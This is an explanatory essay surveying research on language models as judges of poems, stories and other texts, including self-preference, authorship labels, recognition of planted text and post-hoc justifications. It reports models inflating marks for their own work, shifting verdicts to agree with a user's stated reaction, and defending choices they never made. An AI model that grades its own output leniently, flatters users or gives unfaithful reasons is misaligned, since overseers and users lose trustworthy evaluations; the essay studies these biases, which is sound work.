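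As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a study devoted to the contrast that the daughter found by chance. Such a study would have a model rate its own poem or story in the original conversation and again in a fresh one, then compare both ratings with readers' opinions. The closest work is the short-story comparison by Khullar and colleagues, where ratings tended to rise most when a model judged its own story. This suggests that the effect is not confined to code. But a story has no tests to pass, so the comparison can't show whether the higher ratings were less accurate. The remaining evidence is indirect, and concerns how well models judge literary texts and what happens to their judgements when somebody changes one part of the context.

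### What models reward when no author is named

Tutone and colleagues also tested a language model as a judge. Half of their 200 stories came from a collection of human-written stories, and five language models wrote the other half. The judge and human raters saw only the text of each story and rated it out of 5 on eleven qualities. The results for five of these qualities show the range.

| Quality | People, on human stories | People, on model stories | Judge, on human stories | Judge, on model stories |
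|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People rated the two groups of stories largely equal. Only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant, and both favoured the models' stories. The judge rated the models' stories higher on all eleven qualities and gave them all full marks on six. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but the judge gave full marks to the work of five models, so it looks more like a general preference for machine-written prose.

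It is easy to overstate the judge's preference for the models' stories, because people also leaned towards them on ten of the eleven qualities, though mostly by amounts that chance could explain. On creativity, the models' lead was 0.11 points with people and 0.10 with the judge. Only the judge's result is statistically significant, because its marks hardly vary. The judge did favour the models' stories much more than people did on novelty (0.70 points compared with 0.15), fluency and flexibility. The cap at 5 may also hide a stronger preference, since the models' stories have almost no room to do better when a person's story already has a 4.90.

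The judge's marks are also a poor guide to individual stories. On six of the qualities, it gave all the models' stories the same mark, so the marks can't distinguish between them. For the human stories, Tutone and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares how two judges order every possible pair. Without ties, it is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation for creativity was 0.23, which without ties would mean agreement on about 62 pairs out of 100. For surprise it was 0.01, no better than chance. The highest was 0.31, for elaboration, which depends partly on simple features such as length and detail.

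Part of this low agreement must come from people's disagreements with one another, which limit how well any judge could match their ratings. But the judge's creativity ratings also seem to reflect different qualities. People's ratings correlated with novelty, originality and surprise, among other qualities, while the judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration and had no detectable correlation with surprise.

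These full marks could mislead anyone who ran the daughter's comparison as an experiment. A story that already scores 5 out of 5 in a fresh context can't score higher in the original conversation, so the experimenter might conclude that the model had no self-attribution bias, even though the scale left no room for a higher score.

A model may also reward different qualities in a story depending on who wrote it. Haim, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts*, studied 997 very short stories by people, each of which had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote another 1,071 stories from the same sets of words. The researchers measured 13 features of each story. Some described how the story's concepts connect, such as the number of steps between them, and others described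 how often it used words linked to emotions such as joy or fear. The researchers then trained a program to predict creativity ratings from these features and checked which features it relied on.

The features about connections predicted people's ratings, and the two models' ratings of the human stories, better than the emotional features did. When the models rated their own stories, the emotional features were the better predictors. Both models also rated their own stories higher than the human ones.

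A feature can predict ratings only if it varies from story to story, so a difference in which features predict ratings doesn't show that the models apply a different standard to their own work. If GPT-3.5 always connects its concepts in much the same way and its stories differ mainly in emotional tone, emotion will be the better predictor even if the standard never changes. Testing for a different standard would require changing the emotional words in a story and seeing whether the rating changed. None of the comparisons includes people's ratings of the models' stories, either, so the higher ratings might be deserved.

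Classical Chinese verse is easier to check against rules than most writing, because Tang poetry follows strict patterns of tone and rhyme. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*, Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025) had six small open models write 15,000 Tang-style poems and score their own and one another's poems from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Experts in classical Chinese literature then rated 150 of the poems without knowing which model had written them. The models systematically overrated poems that resembled Tang verse statistically but broke its rules, and their scores differed significantly from the experts'. Only one expert rated each poem, so the study doesn't measure how much experts agree with one another.

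The poems suggest that all six models could miss the same fault when judging. In Chinese, the word for "willow" sounds like the word for "stay", and poets have long used willows to express the sadness of parting. None of the models made that connection in its poems. A model that doesn't make the connection when it writes is unlikely to notice its absence when it grades, and using another of the six as the judge wouldn't help.

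Ma and colleagues also found that Baichuan, GLM and Mistral tended to rate their own poems higher than other judges did. But these three also gave the highest ratings to poems in general, so their high self-ratings may not reflect a preference for their own work.

### Can a model tell a good poem from a bad one?

The best evidence in the models' favour comes from the 90 poems that Sawicki and colleagues used. A third had appeared in *Poetry*, a leading American magazine, a third in lesser magazines that pay five to ten dollars a poem, and a third in the beginners' section of an online forum, where they had received no positive comments. In an earlier study by other researchers, non-expert readers had rated the same poems for quality. Their ratings had a correlation of −0.33 with the standing of the venue, and they tended to like the beginners' poems best.

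Sawicki and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o the poems 15 at a time and asked them to score each poem and rank the set. They repeated this with many different sets and averaged the results. For quality, the correlation with venue reached 0.87 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.82 for GPT-4o. The correlation depended heavily on how the researchers posed the question. Claude's fell to 0.57 when all 90 poems were in a single prompt, and it was also 0.57 when Claude had to classify each poem alone. A ranking forces a model to put something last, which may be why it works better than asking for a verdict on one poem at a time.

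That is a strong result for models from 2024, but the test uses publication venue as a proxy for merit. The editors of *Poetry* have their own tastes, and a judge might sort the poems by how contemporary or polished they sound. The models may also have seen some of the magazine poems in training, with the poets' names attached. The gap between *Poetry* and a beginners' forum is also wide. Answering the daughter's question about one competent poem, or choosing between two drafts by the same model, requires finer distinctions.

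Models do much worse on such fine distinctions. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study from ByteDance, collected 1,800 pairs of texts that models had written in response to the same request, in English or Chinese. The researchers removed texts with serious mistakes and tried to match the texts in each pair for length. Trained annotators rated each text from 0 to 3, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text. Fourteen language models then judged which text in each pair was better, and agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

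The paper treats this as indistinguishable from chance. That seems slightly too harsh, because a single judge scoring 53.9% over 1,800 pairs would be about three standard errors above 50%. The best of the fourteen reached 68.7% in English. A score of 100% is also not a realistic target, because one annotator in three could disagree with the answer counted as correct. Still, a judge that does only a little better than guessing is not much help in choosing between two drafts.

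Models that reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o3, had no advantage as judges. The paper reports 81.8% for "generative reward models", which researchers train specifically to score texts and which write out their reasoning before choosing. But that is the score of one such model in English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the two others scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. The results table also gives two unrelated reward models identical English scores in seven of eight genres. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison between types of reward model needs checking.

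The two sets of results are consistent if models can tell an accomplished poem from a clumsy one but can't tell which of two accomplished poems is better. In that case, the ferry poem's scores of 8 and 6 may both mean little more than "competent", and a slight influence from the conversation could determine which score the model gives.

### A steady judge can still be a bad one

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether GPT models can tell literary writing from nonsense that sounds literary. According to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Star, he began with three short, deliberately flat sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched variations by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir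 and technical jargon, and asked the models many times to rate them out of 10 for literary quality.

Heilig tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and found that they consistently rated nonsense above plainer text, even with reasoning switched on. They gave a high rating to a phrase from the far end of the series that began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". Adding such nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower how the models rated it.

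The work had not been peer reviewed, and the AFP report gives no scores, so it is unclear how large the effect is or whether ratings climb at every step. But *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) had already described a similar weakness in earlier models, which rated statements for profundity on a five-point scale. Some prompts even warned the model with an example, "This life is nothing short of a summoning rekindling of karmic complexity", and explained that the words mean nothing together.

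Heilig's result matters here because it doesn't depend on the model having written the text in the conversation. The model repeatedly gives a high mark to somebody else's sentence. Suppose a model gives the flat text a 4 and the nonsense an 8 in every conversation, regardless of who wrote them. The difference between contexts is zero, so the model passes the daughter's test. Yet it always ranks the worse text above the better one, which gives an AUROC of 0, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

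The model in this example responds to features of the text that have little to do with its quality. Rare words and a dark atmosphere are common in serious fiction, so a judge that had learned to look for them would be right quite often on ordinary prose. Heilig's variations separate those features from whether the text makes sense, and the model's marks depend on the features.

Repeating the question many times averages out chance, but it only gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong mark. In *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction*, Otsuka (2025) had six models rate ten Japanese science fiction stories, in English translation, in seven separate sessions. On a measure of consistency where 1 is perfect, the models ranged from 0.35 to 1.00. The least consistent model could easily give the same poem different marks in two fresh conversations by chance. But the most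 consistent model isn't necessarily the best critic, just as the readers who preferred the beginners' poems weren't good critics simply because many of them agreed.

Rating the "literary quality" of an isolated sentence is an odd task, and a reader who suspected an experimental poem might be generous too. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge philosopher who was not involved in the research, told AFP that a model's judgement can evidently "short circuit" in this way, but that he isn't sure people are so different. The study of the 90 poems gives some support to his doubt. Neither point makes the marks more useful to someone who wants to know whether a sentence is good.

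Heilig also noticed that, after he published a similar experiment, GPT began to describe some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He suspects that somebody at OpenAI modified the chatbot to recognise them. The phrases could also have reached the model through its training data. Either way, the model's rating of a published test phrase is now weak evidence of how it would rate a new one.

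### What the word "AI" does to a verdict

So far the text has changed while the context has stayed the same. Researchers have also kept literary texts the same and changed the author's name.

In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells the same trivial story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 styles. They chose 30 of these from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in the same 30 styles, which include a sonnet, a dream and Cockney dialect. For each style, 556 people and 13 language models then chose which of the two passages matched it better. One group saw no authors' names, a second saw the right names, and a third saw the names swapped. The table shows how often each kind of judge chose GPT-4's passage.

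| | No names | Right names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Moving the human author's name from one passage to the other, with the text unchanged, shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. Each of the 13 models shifted more than people did. Without names, the models had no overall preference. Compared with no names, correct names lowered the share of times they chose GPT-4's passages by 19.6 points, while swapped names raised it by 14.7.

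Haverals and Martin also repeated the test on the models without Queneau's name, because the name could itself be evidence of quality. He invented the exercise, so it is reasonable to expect his sonnet to be a good example of what he meant. They used the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and then "a human" and "an award-winning AI". The pattern remained, with effects of similar size. In a second study, 14 models judged passages by all 14, and the labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points. The AI label counted against a passage regardless of which model had written it. *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026) reports a bias in the same direction.

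The judges were choosing the better match to a style, which is a narrower question than whether a passage is good. The 34.3 points also can't be compared directly with the half a point by which labels moved the ratings of code patches. When a model must choose between two passages it would rate almost equally, a small change in either rating can flip the choice. If it would rate them 7.1 and 7.0, lowering the first by 0.2 reverses the choice, even though that is a small change on a 10-point scale.

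Haverals and Martin also report that judges counted the same feature in a passage's favour under one label and against it under the other. The daughter's model did something similar when it praised the rhymes as plain and later faulted them as predictable. The brief could justify that change, but a judge can't learn from an "AI" label whether a passage sounds Cockney.

These results seem to conflict with self-attribution bias. If a poem's place in the assistant turn worked like the label "AI-authored", the model should have judged the poem more harshly in the original conversation than in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues found the opposite with code and, less firmly, with short stories. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* also found that the label "self" raised scores. So the label "AI-authored" lowers scores while "self" raises them, although both can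 be true of the same text. Perhaps this is because the first label contrasts machines with people and the second contrasts the model with other writers. Only an experiment that gave the same poems both labels could show which effect is stronger.

A judgement made in a fresh context may also depend on who the model thinks wrote the poem. When the daughter pastes in the poem without comment, the model may assume she wrote it, since many people who show somebody a poem did. The 6 it gives might then be a polite mark for an amateur's work. If she had added that an AI wrote it, the mark could have been even lower.

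### Choosing from a list the model wrote

Writers often use a model for something smaller than a whole poem. The daughter might ask for twenty possible titles and then ask which is best. Producing the titles and judging them turn out to be connected.

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for 200 names of fictional cities. The model wrote the list theme by theme. It followed Springdale with Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell, and it based other runs of names on gemstones, chess terms and medieval trades. The researchers then asked the model which of two names it preferred, using 50 wordings of the question and showing each pair in both orders. Across nearly all the wordings, Gemini favoured names from some themes, such as mythology and ancient cities, and rejected names from others,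 such as chess and medieval trades. The themes it had used to write the list therefore helped to predict which names it later chose.

This doesn't mean that Gemini's own list influenced its choices. When the researchers shuffled the names, a model could still sort them into much the same themes, so the themes are recognisable from the names alone. A judge that had never seen the list might also prefer Olympus to Cooper's Barrel. The researchers didn't compare Gemini's list with one by another author, or test whether a name does better when the judge can see the rest of the list. The paper also contradicts itself about how a name's place in the list matters. One passage reports that models tended to prefer names from later themes but earlier names within a theme, while another reports simply a preference for earlier names.

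The evidence on wording and order is clearer. In another test, on baby names, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first in the question 82% of the time, though a name's position has no bearing on its quality. When asked "which one would you put first?", Gemini overwhelmingly chose by alphabetical order, an understandable misreading of the question. Nobody can explain why many other wordings strengthened one preference and weakened another.

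Blumer and colleagues also measured how much the choices contradicted one another. If a model prefers Ada to Beth, Beth to Clara and Clara to Ada, no ranking fits all three choices, so at least one must be discarded. For most wordings, 10% to 28% of the choices between names had to be discarded before the rest fitted a single ranking. Using the majority choice across all 50 wordings for each pair reduced the figure to 7%. For numbers, where there is even less to judge, it was still 17% with majority choices.

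Names and numbers are very different from poems, and the researchers mostly used the smaller, cheaper models. They chose short items because it is hard to work out what a model responds to in a longer text. But a title is about as short as the name of a city. If the daughter wants help choosing one, she can ask about each pair of titles in both orders and discard any preference that changes with the order.

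## Which part of the context changes the verdict?

The daughter's two conversations differ in several ways at once, so she can't tell what caused the gap between 8 and 6. The table lists the main possible causes and what happens to each when she opens a new conversation.

| Possible cause | Original conversation | Fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of who wrote the text | Usually absent, though the assistant turn implies it | Absent unless somebody adds one |
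| Recognition of the model's own text | Possible from the style, the request and the turn | Possible from the style alone |
| Familiar wording | Present | Present, perhaps more weakly |
| Real quality | Present | Present |
| The user's reaction | Often present | Absent |
| The task and setting | Writing a poem | Reviewing a poem |

A factor that acts equally in both conversations can make both marks too high, but it can't create a gap between them. An explanation of the gap also has to fit two results from the code study by Khullar and colleagues. Moving a patch into the assistant turn raised its rating most when the judge had written it, and naming an author in a fresh context changed the rating much less.

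### What a label adds

A model might rate a text higher just because it is told that it wrote the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* isolates this cause well, because its judges had no prose style to recognise. Ten models each made 30 selections of the 20 most useful story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7, first without labels and later with the label "your own selection" or "another language model". For the second round, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with selections by other models that it had rated almost equally.

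The average gap of 0.43 points between the two labels could come from judges crediting themselves or penalising others. Comparing each score with the unlabelled one shows that the source of the gap varied between judges.

| Judge | Change with the "self" label | Change with the "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
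| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Six of the ten judges raised their marks for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's, as Gemini did. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 only the second. So a developer who tells GPT-5.5 that another model wrote a text, hoping for an impartial reading, will probably get a harsher one.

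The researchers repeated the test with 90 research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "self" label raised the overall score by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The label therefore did not simply raise the judge's scores across the board.

Khullar and colleagues found that labels did little, and most of their apparent disagreement with these results is about what counts as little. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is equivalent to about 0.65 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the shift for research proposals was only 0.20. Khullar and colleagues typically saw differences of up to half a point. The label study had 4,800 labelled ratings of story ingredients, enough to detect a small effect reliably. The subject may matter too, because a judge can find the flaw in a bad patch but has nothing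 as definite to look for when rating the originality of a list of story ingredients.

When a label names a particular model, that model's reputation can also affect the score. According to the same paper, Saraf and colleagues found in 2025 that the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them. Claude therefore appeared biased towards its own work and Gemini against its own, but both may have been responding to the names. The anonymous labels "your own" and "another language model" avoid this problem.

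In an ordinary conversation, nobody states who wrote the poem. A label effect could explain the daughter's gap only if placing text in the assistant turn worked like a "self" label. If it did, the assistant turn should raise the rating of any text, including text the model didn't write. In the code study, ratings often didn't rise, although the judges may have been told that another model had written those patches.

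### Can a model recognise its own writing?

A model might also recognise its own text without a label. The claim that this leads to favouritism goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They showed pairs of news article summaries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In each pair, the model had written one summary, and a different model or a person had written the other. They asked the model which summary was better and, separately, which one it had written.

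GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also preferred its own summaries more strongly than their quality seemed to justify, since human readers chose them over GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63%. After being trained on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both did so with more than 90% accuracy. Across the trained versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

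Panickssery and colleagues accept that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Training a model to pick its own summary from a pair might simply teach it to keep picking that summary when asked which is better. The researchers also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, and these followed the same trend, which is some evidence against that objection.

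Recognition got worse when the models saw one summary at a time, which is a more serious problem for the ferry poem example because the daughter presented the poem on its own. GPT-4 then answered that it had written almost none of the summaries. On average, it put the probability that it was the author at about 4% for its own summaries and about 20% for Llama 2's.

Newer models do better in some conditions. In their experiment with planted preferences, Wang and colleagues asked models whether they had written the text in the assistant turn. They report balanced accuracy, which averages how often the model labels planted text as not its own and how often it labels genuine text as its own. Guessing gives 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 55% and 68%, depending on where the planted text appeared. It never mislabelled genuine text, so correctly labelling 35% of the planted passages gave it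 a score of (35 + 100)/2, or about 68%.

Claude Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the passages planted in its reasoning when the researchers used the most helpful prompt. But when they only asked models to continue a conversation in which somebody had replaced a turn, the models almost never mentioned the change. A model's ability to recognise a text when asked doesn't show that it does so every time it grades one.

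The models also relied on cues only loosely connected with authorship. Rewriting the planted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to flag it, and imitating the target model's own answers made detection less likely. In one set of coding transcripts, stray formatting tags revealed which turns were planted. Claude Opus 4.6 judged nearly all the coding transcripts it saw to be not its own, including most of the successful ones it had written.

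Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own when the attempt had succeeded. This offers another explanation for the correlation in the summary experiment. If a model tends to claim good work, it will also tend to give high ratings to the texts it claims, even if recognition has no effect on the rating. Panickssery and colleagues checked that training had not improved the models' summaries, but this doesn't rule out that explanation.

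A model's predictions can also depend on who wrote a text when the model reports nothing about its author. *From Simulation to Enaction* measures this with entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, and it rises as the probability spreads across more tokens. The researchers gave five chat models their own and one another's answers to 20 prompts. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models' answers. The difference was roughly zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 in models with about 70 billion. The version of Llama that had not yet had chat training showed no such difference.

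Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct processed its own text most differently from other models' text when the text was in the assistant turn. Placing a model's own text there also raised ratings most in the code study. The link is only suggestive, because these models did not rate anything, but the result shows that a model can process its own text differently in its own turn even without an authorship label. In OLMo-3, an open model whose training stages are public, the difference first appeared when the model learned to imitate example answers, and at that stage only in the assistant turn. Later training stages extended it to text elsewhere.

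A model's ability to tell a user that it didn't write a reply seems to work differently from this drop in entropy. In the same study, the researchers asked Llama to think of a food and wrote the first words of its reply, "Haggis is". Llama used activations stored while it read the request to report that somebody had planted these words. The researchers confirmed this by altering those activations. A fresh context without the daughter's request removes this information, so the model could recognise the ferry poem only from the poem itself.

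### Wording the model finds easy to predict

A judge could favour its own writing without recognising it, because the wording is easy for it to predict. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. If a model gives the words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a line begins "The ferry" and continues "turns for home tonight". If the model gives those four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options at each word. If another poet continues the line with "limps past its echo" and the model gives those words probabilities of 1/64, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/64, the perplexity is 16.

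Models mostly choose likely words, so a model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model. According to *From Simulation to Enaction*, Wataoka and colleagues showed in 2024 that judges favour low-perplexity text regardless of who wrote it. If so, the bias would help a judge's own work most often, but it would help equally predictable text by another writer just as much.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* argues against this explanation. Each model tended to choose particular story ingredients, and a simple program could identify which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But on average, the judges did not favour their own selections after the researchers adjusted for quality and strictness. This is evidence against a preference for familiar content, but only weak evidence about familiar wording.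 The perplexity explanation depends on each model's own phrasing, which the design deliberately removed by drawing all the ingredients from the same list of finished sentences.

If familiar wording does raise a rating, it will do so in a new conversation too, because the poem's wording is the same there. A new conversation therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral rating, and even the 6 may be too high.

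The effect may not be equally strong in both conversations, though, because perplexity depends on the preceding text. The daughter's request mentions a ferry pilot, which makes words such as "harbour" easier to predict. Chat models also predict the next word with more certainty in the assistant turn. The same poem could therefore have lower perplexity in the original conversation, so familiar wording might also explain part of the gap.

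Two comparisons would help to separate familiarity from recognition. The first measures each poem's perplexity in both contexts and checks whether the poems that become more predictable also gain more marks. The second puts a stranger's poem in the assistant turn, one as predictable to the judge as its own work. If predictability is the cause, the stranger's poem should gain as much as the judge's own. If the judge has to recognise the poem as its own, the stranger's should gain less, unless the judge mistakes it for its own work.

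### How much self-preference survives a fair comparison?

A judge that ranks its own work first may be right. In the unlabelled round with story ingredients, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above other models' selections, the largest gap among the ten judges, but nearly all the other judges also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the lowest score for its own selections relative to other models' selections, rating its own 0.90 points lower.

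After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). This excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same few marks. Including them raises the average to 0.18, so the conclusion depends partly on the decision to exclude them. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary between them, they found no significant average effect but large differences between judges.

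Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by studying cases where the judge's own answer is known to be worse. Even then, a vote for that answer may be a guess rather than favouritism, as Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. A model that got a mathematical question wrong may also be unable to identify the right answer when given two to choose from, whoever wrote them.

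Their remedy is to replace the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer by another model, keep the competing answer the same, and ask again:

self-preference = P(vote for its own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answer 50% of the time and for the other model's wrong answer 45% of the time. Under the usual method, its self-preference would be 50%, but only 5 percentage points of that depend on who wrote the answer.

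Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this baseline, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained, but the results varied widely.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
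| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

For Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, more than a third of the apparent bias remained. Larger models tended to retain more of it. The average can hide self-preference because it mixes judges that favour themselves with judges that do the opposite. *Verification Mirage* found a similar excess for medical images.

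The GPT-4 result is a problem for the original claim because it comes from one of the two sets of news articles that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary less often than it chose an equally unsuccessful summary by another model. But there were only 104 such cases, and GPT-5, rather than a panel of people, decided which summaries were inferior.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of equal quality instead. Two models that took no other part in the experiment scored all the answers, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. Each of 20 judges then chose between its own answer and an equal one twice, with the order swapped the second time. A vote for itself counted only if the judge chose its own answer both times.

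LongCat-Flash-Chat, an open model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%. To get a baseline, the researchers gave each judge pairs of answers by other models and designated one answer in each pair in advance. LongCat chose the designated answer both times in 43.4% of pairs and Claude in 42.2%. LongCat therefore chose its own answer 30.7 points more often than its baseline, and Claude 22.9 points less often. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to their baselines.

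A score close to zero doesn't always mean that a judge is fair. One of those three, Llama-3.2-3B, almost never chose the same answer in both orders, so it had no consistent preference to measure. The baseline also can't remove a general preference that the judge's own answers happen to satisfy. If LongCat writes long answers and prefers long answers, it will score above its baseline even if it doesn't favour answers for being its own.

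The experiments by Roytburg and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues help interpret the 6 the daughter got in a fresh context, but not the two-point gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might score its own poem a point too low in a new conversation and still score it two points higher when it appears in one of the model's own turns. So its harsh scoring in one test is compatible with the leniency Khullar and colleagues found in other Claude models.

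### The user's reaction

The daughter told the model that the last line had made her smile, and a sycophantic model would raise its mark to agree with her. The models that Kim and Khashabi tested usually adopted a different answer when a user casually proposed it without reasons, even though the questions had right answers. A poem has no right mark, so there is even less to stop a model from agreeing with the user.

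However, a reaction such as the daughter's can't explain the whole effect in code. When Khullar and colleagues asked for a patch and a rating in the same turn, no user had commented on the patch, yet the ratings still separated good patches from bad ones less well than in a fresh context. When the user asked for the rating in a later turn, they didn't express an opinion either. The follow-up question might still sound like an invitation to approve, but if that were the cause, other models' patches should have benefited about as much as the judge's own.

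For the ferry poem, her remark remains a plausible cause. She could test this by saying that the last line made her smile, that it fell flat, or nothing about it at all, while keeping the poem, the turn and the question the same. If the mark changes with her opinion, and by as much for a poem by somebody else, the model is responding to her rather than to its own authorship.

### Any change of setting

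Finally, the mark might change because almost any change of setting shifts a model's opinions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The models made these choices while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task.

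For each question, the researchers compared the choices in every pair of settings. With Llama-3.3-70B, the choices differed significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons, or 37%. Rewording the question made a significant difference in 10% of comparisons, and changing how randomly the model picks its words did so in 5%, which is about the test's false-alarm rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting of the five models, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons.

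The setting also affected answers to questions with a factual basis. Across all five models, it changed the choices in 31% of comparisons on life expectancy and democracy, compared with 40% on matters of taste. In a second experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, such as saving lives or receiving money. The overall order barely changed between settings, but 61% of the outcomes moved significantly between at least two settings. The setting may also change judgements of poems only when the choice is close.

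Asking the models without giving them a task did not produce a neutral opinion either. There, they reasoned formally and with hedges, and all five placed the countries of the Global North higher than they did on average across the settings. Opening a conversation with a bare request to mark a poem is likewise one setting among many, so there is no special reason to treat the resulting mark as the model's real opinion.

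Trhlik and colleagues did not ask models to judge their own work, and they can't tell whether the settings changed the models' preferences or the models' guesses about what the user expected. This kind of general sensitivity also explains the code results poorly, because rewording the fresh-context prompt barely changed those ratings. No one has made the same comparison for the ferry poem. The daughter would have to paste it into several new conversations, introducing it differently each time, for example as a school competition entry or a draft for a greetings card, and see whether those marks also differ by two points.

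## Do the stated reasons produce the verdict or follow it?

In both conversations, the model explained its mark by pointing to features of the poem. It never mentioned the daughter's smile, which turn contained the poem, or the task it was doing, though any of these may have affected the mark. These omissions don't prove the stated reasons false, because a mark can have several causes. To test whether the reasons affected the mark, researchers have to intervene. They can tell a model that it chose something it didn't, supply a reason in advance, ask for the reasons before the mark, or alter the model's activations.

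### Explaining a choice the model did not make

The experiment in which people defended photographs they had rejected now has a counterpart for language models. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, first tested people who were comparing chatbot replies. Companies train chat models partly on such comparisons, in which workers see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Wu gave 50 online workers 20 pairs each. After four of the choices, the next page showed the rejected reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the worker to justify choosing it.

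The workers objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, fewer than the 13% that people noticed at the time with faces. One worker had picked a reply that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed a reply in which Lucifer is itself a planet, and the worker praised its specific and accurate information. But nine workers who had objected to none of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Perhaps they hadn't objected because they took the swaps for a fault in the website.

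Wu then gave 15 language models 200 pairs of replies. Each model chose one reply from each pair and explained why. If it chose B, the next message began "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made A the stronger reply. In a second version, the model first answered with only the letter of its choice.

| Who explained the choice | What they could still see | False accounts accepted |
|---|---|---|
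| 50 people | Only the reply they had rejected | 91% |
| Nine of the models | Both replies, their choice and their reasons | At most 1.5% |
| The other six models | Both replies, their choice and their reasons | 4.1% to 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, without its reasons | Both replies and the letter it had chosen | 51.7% |

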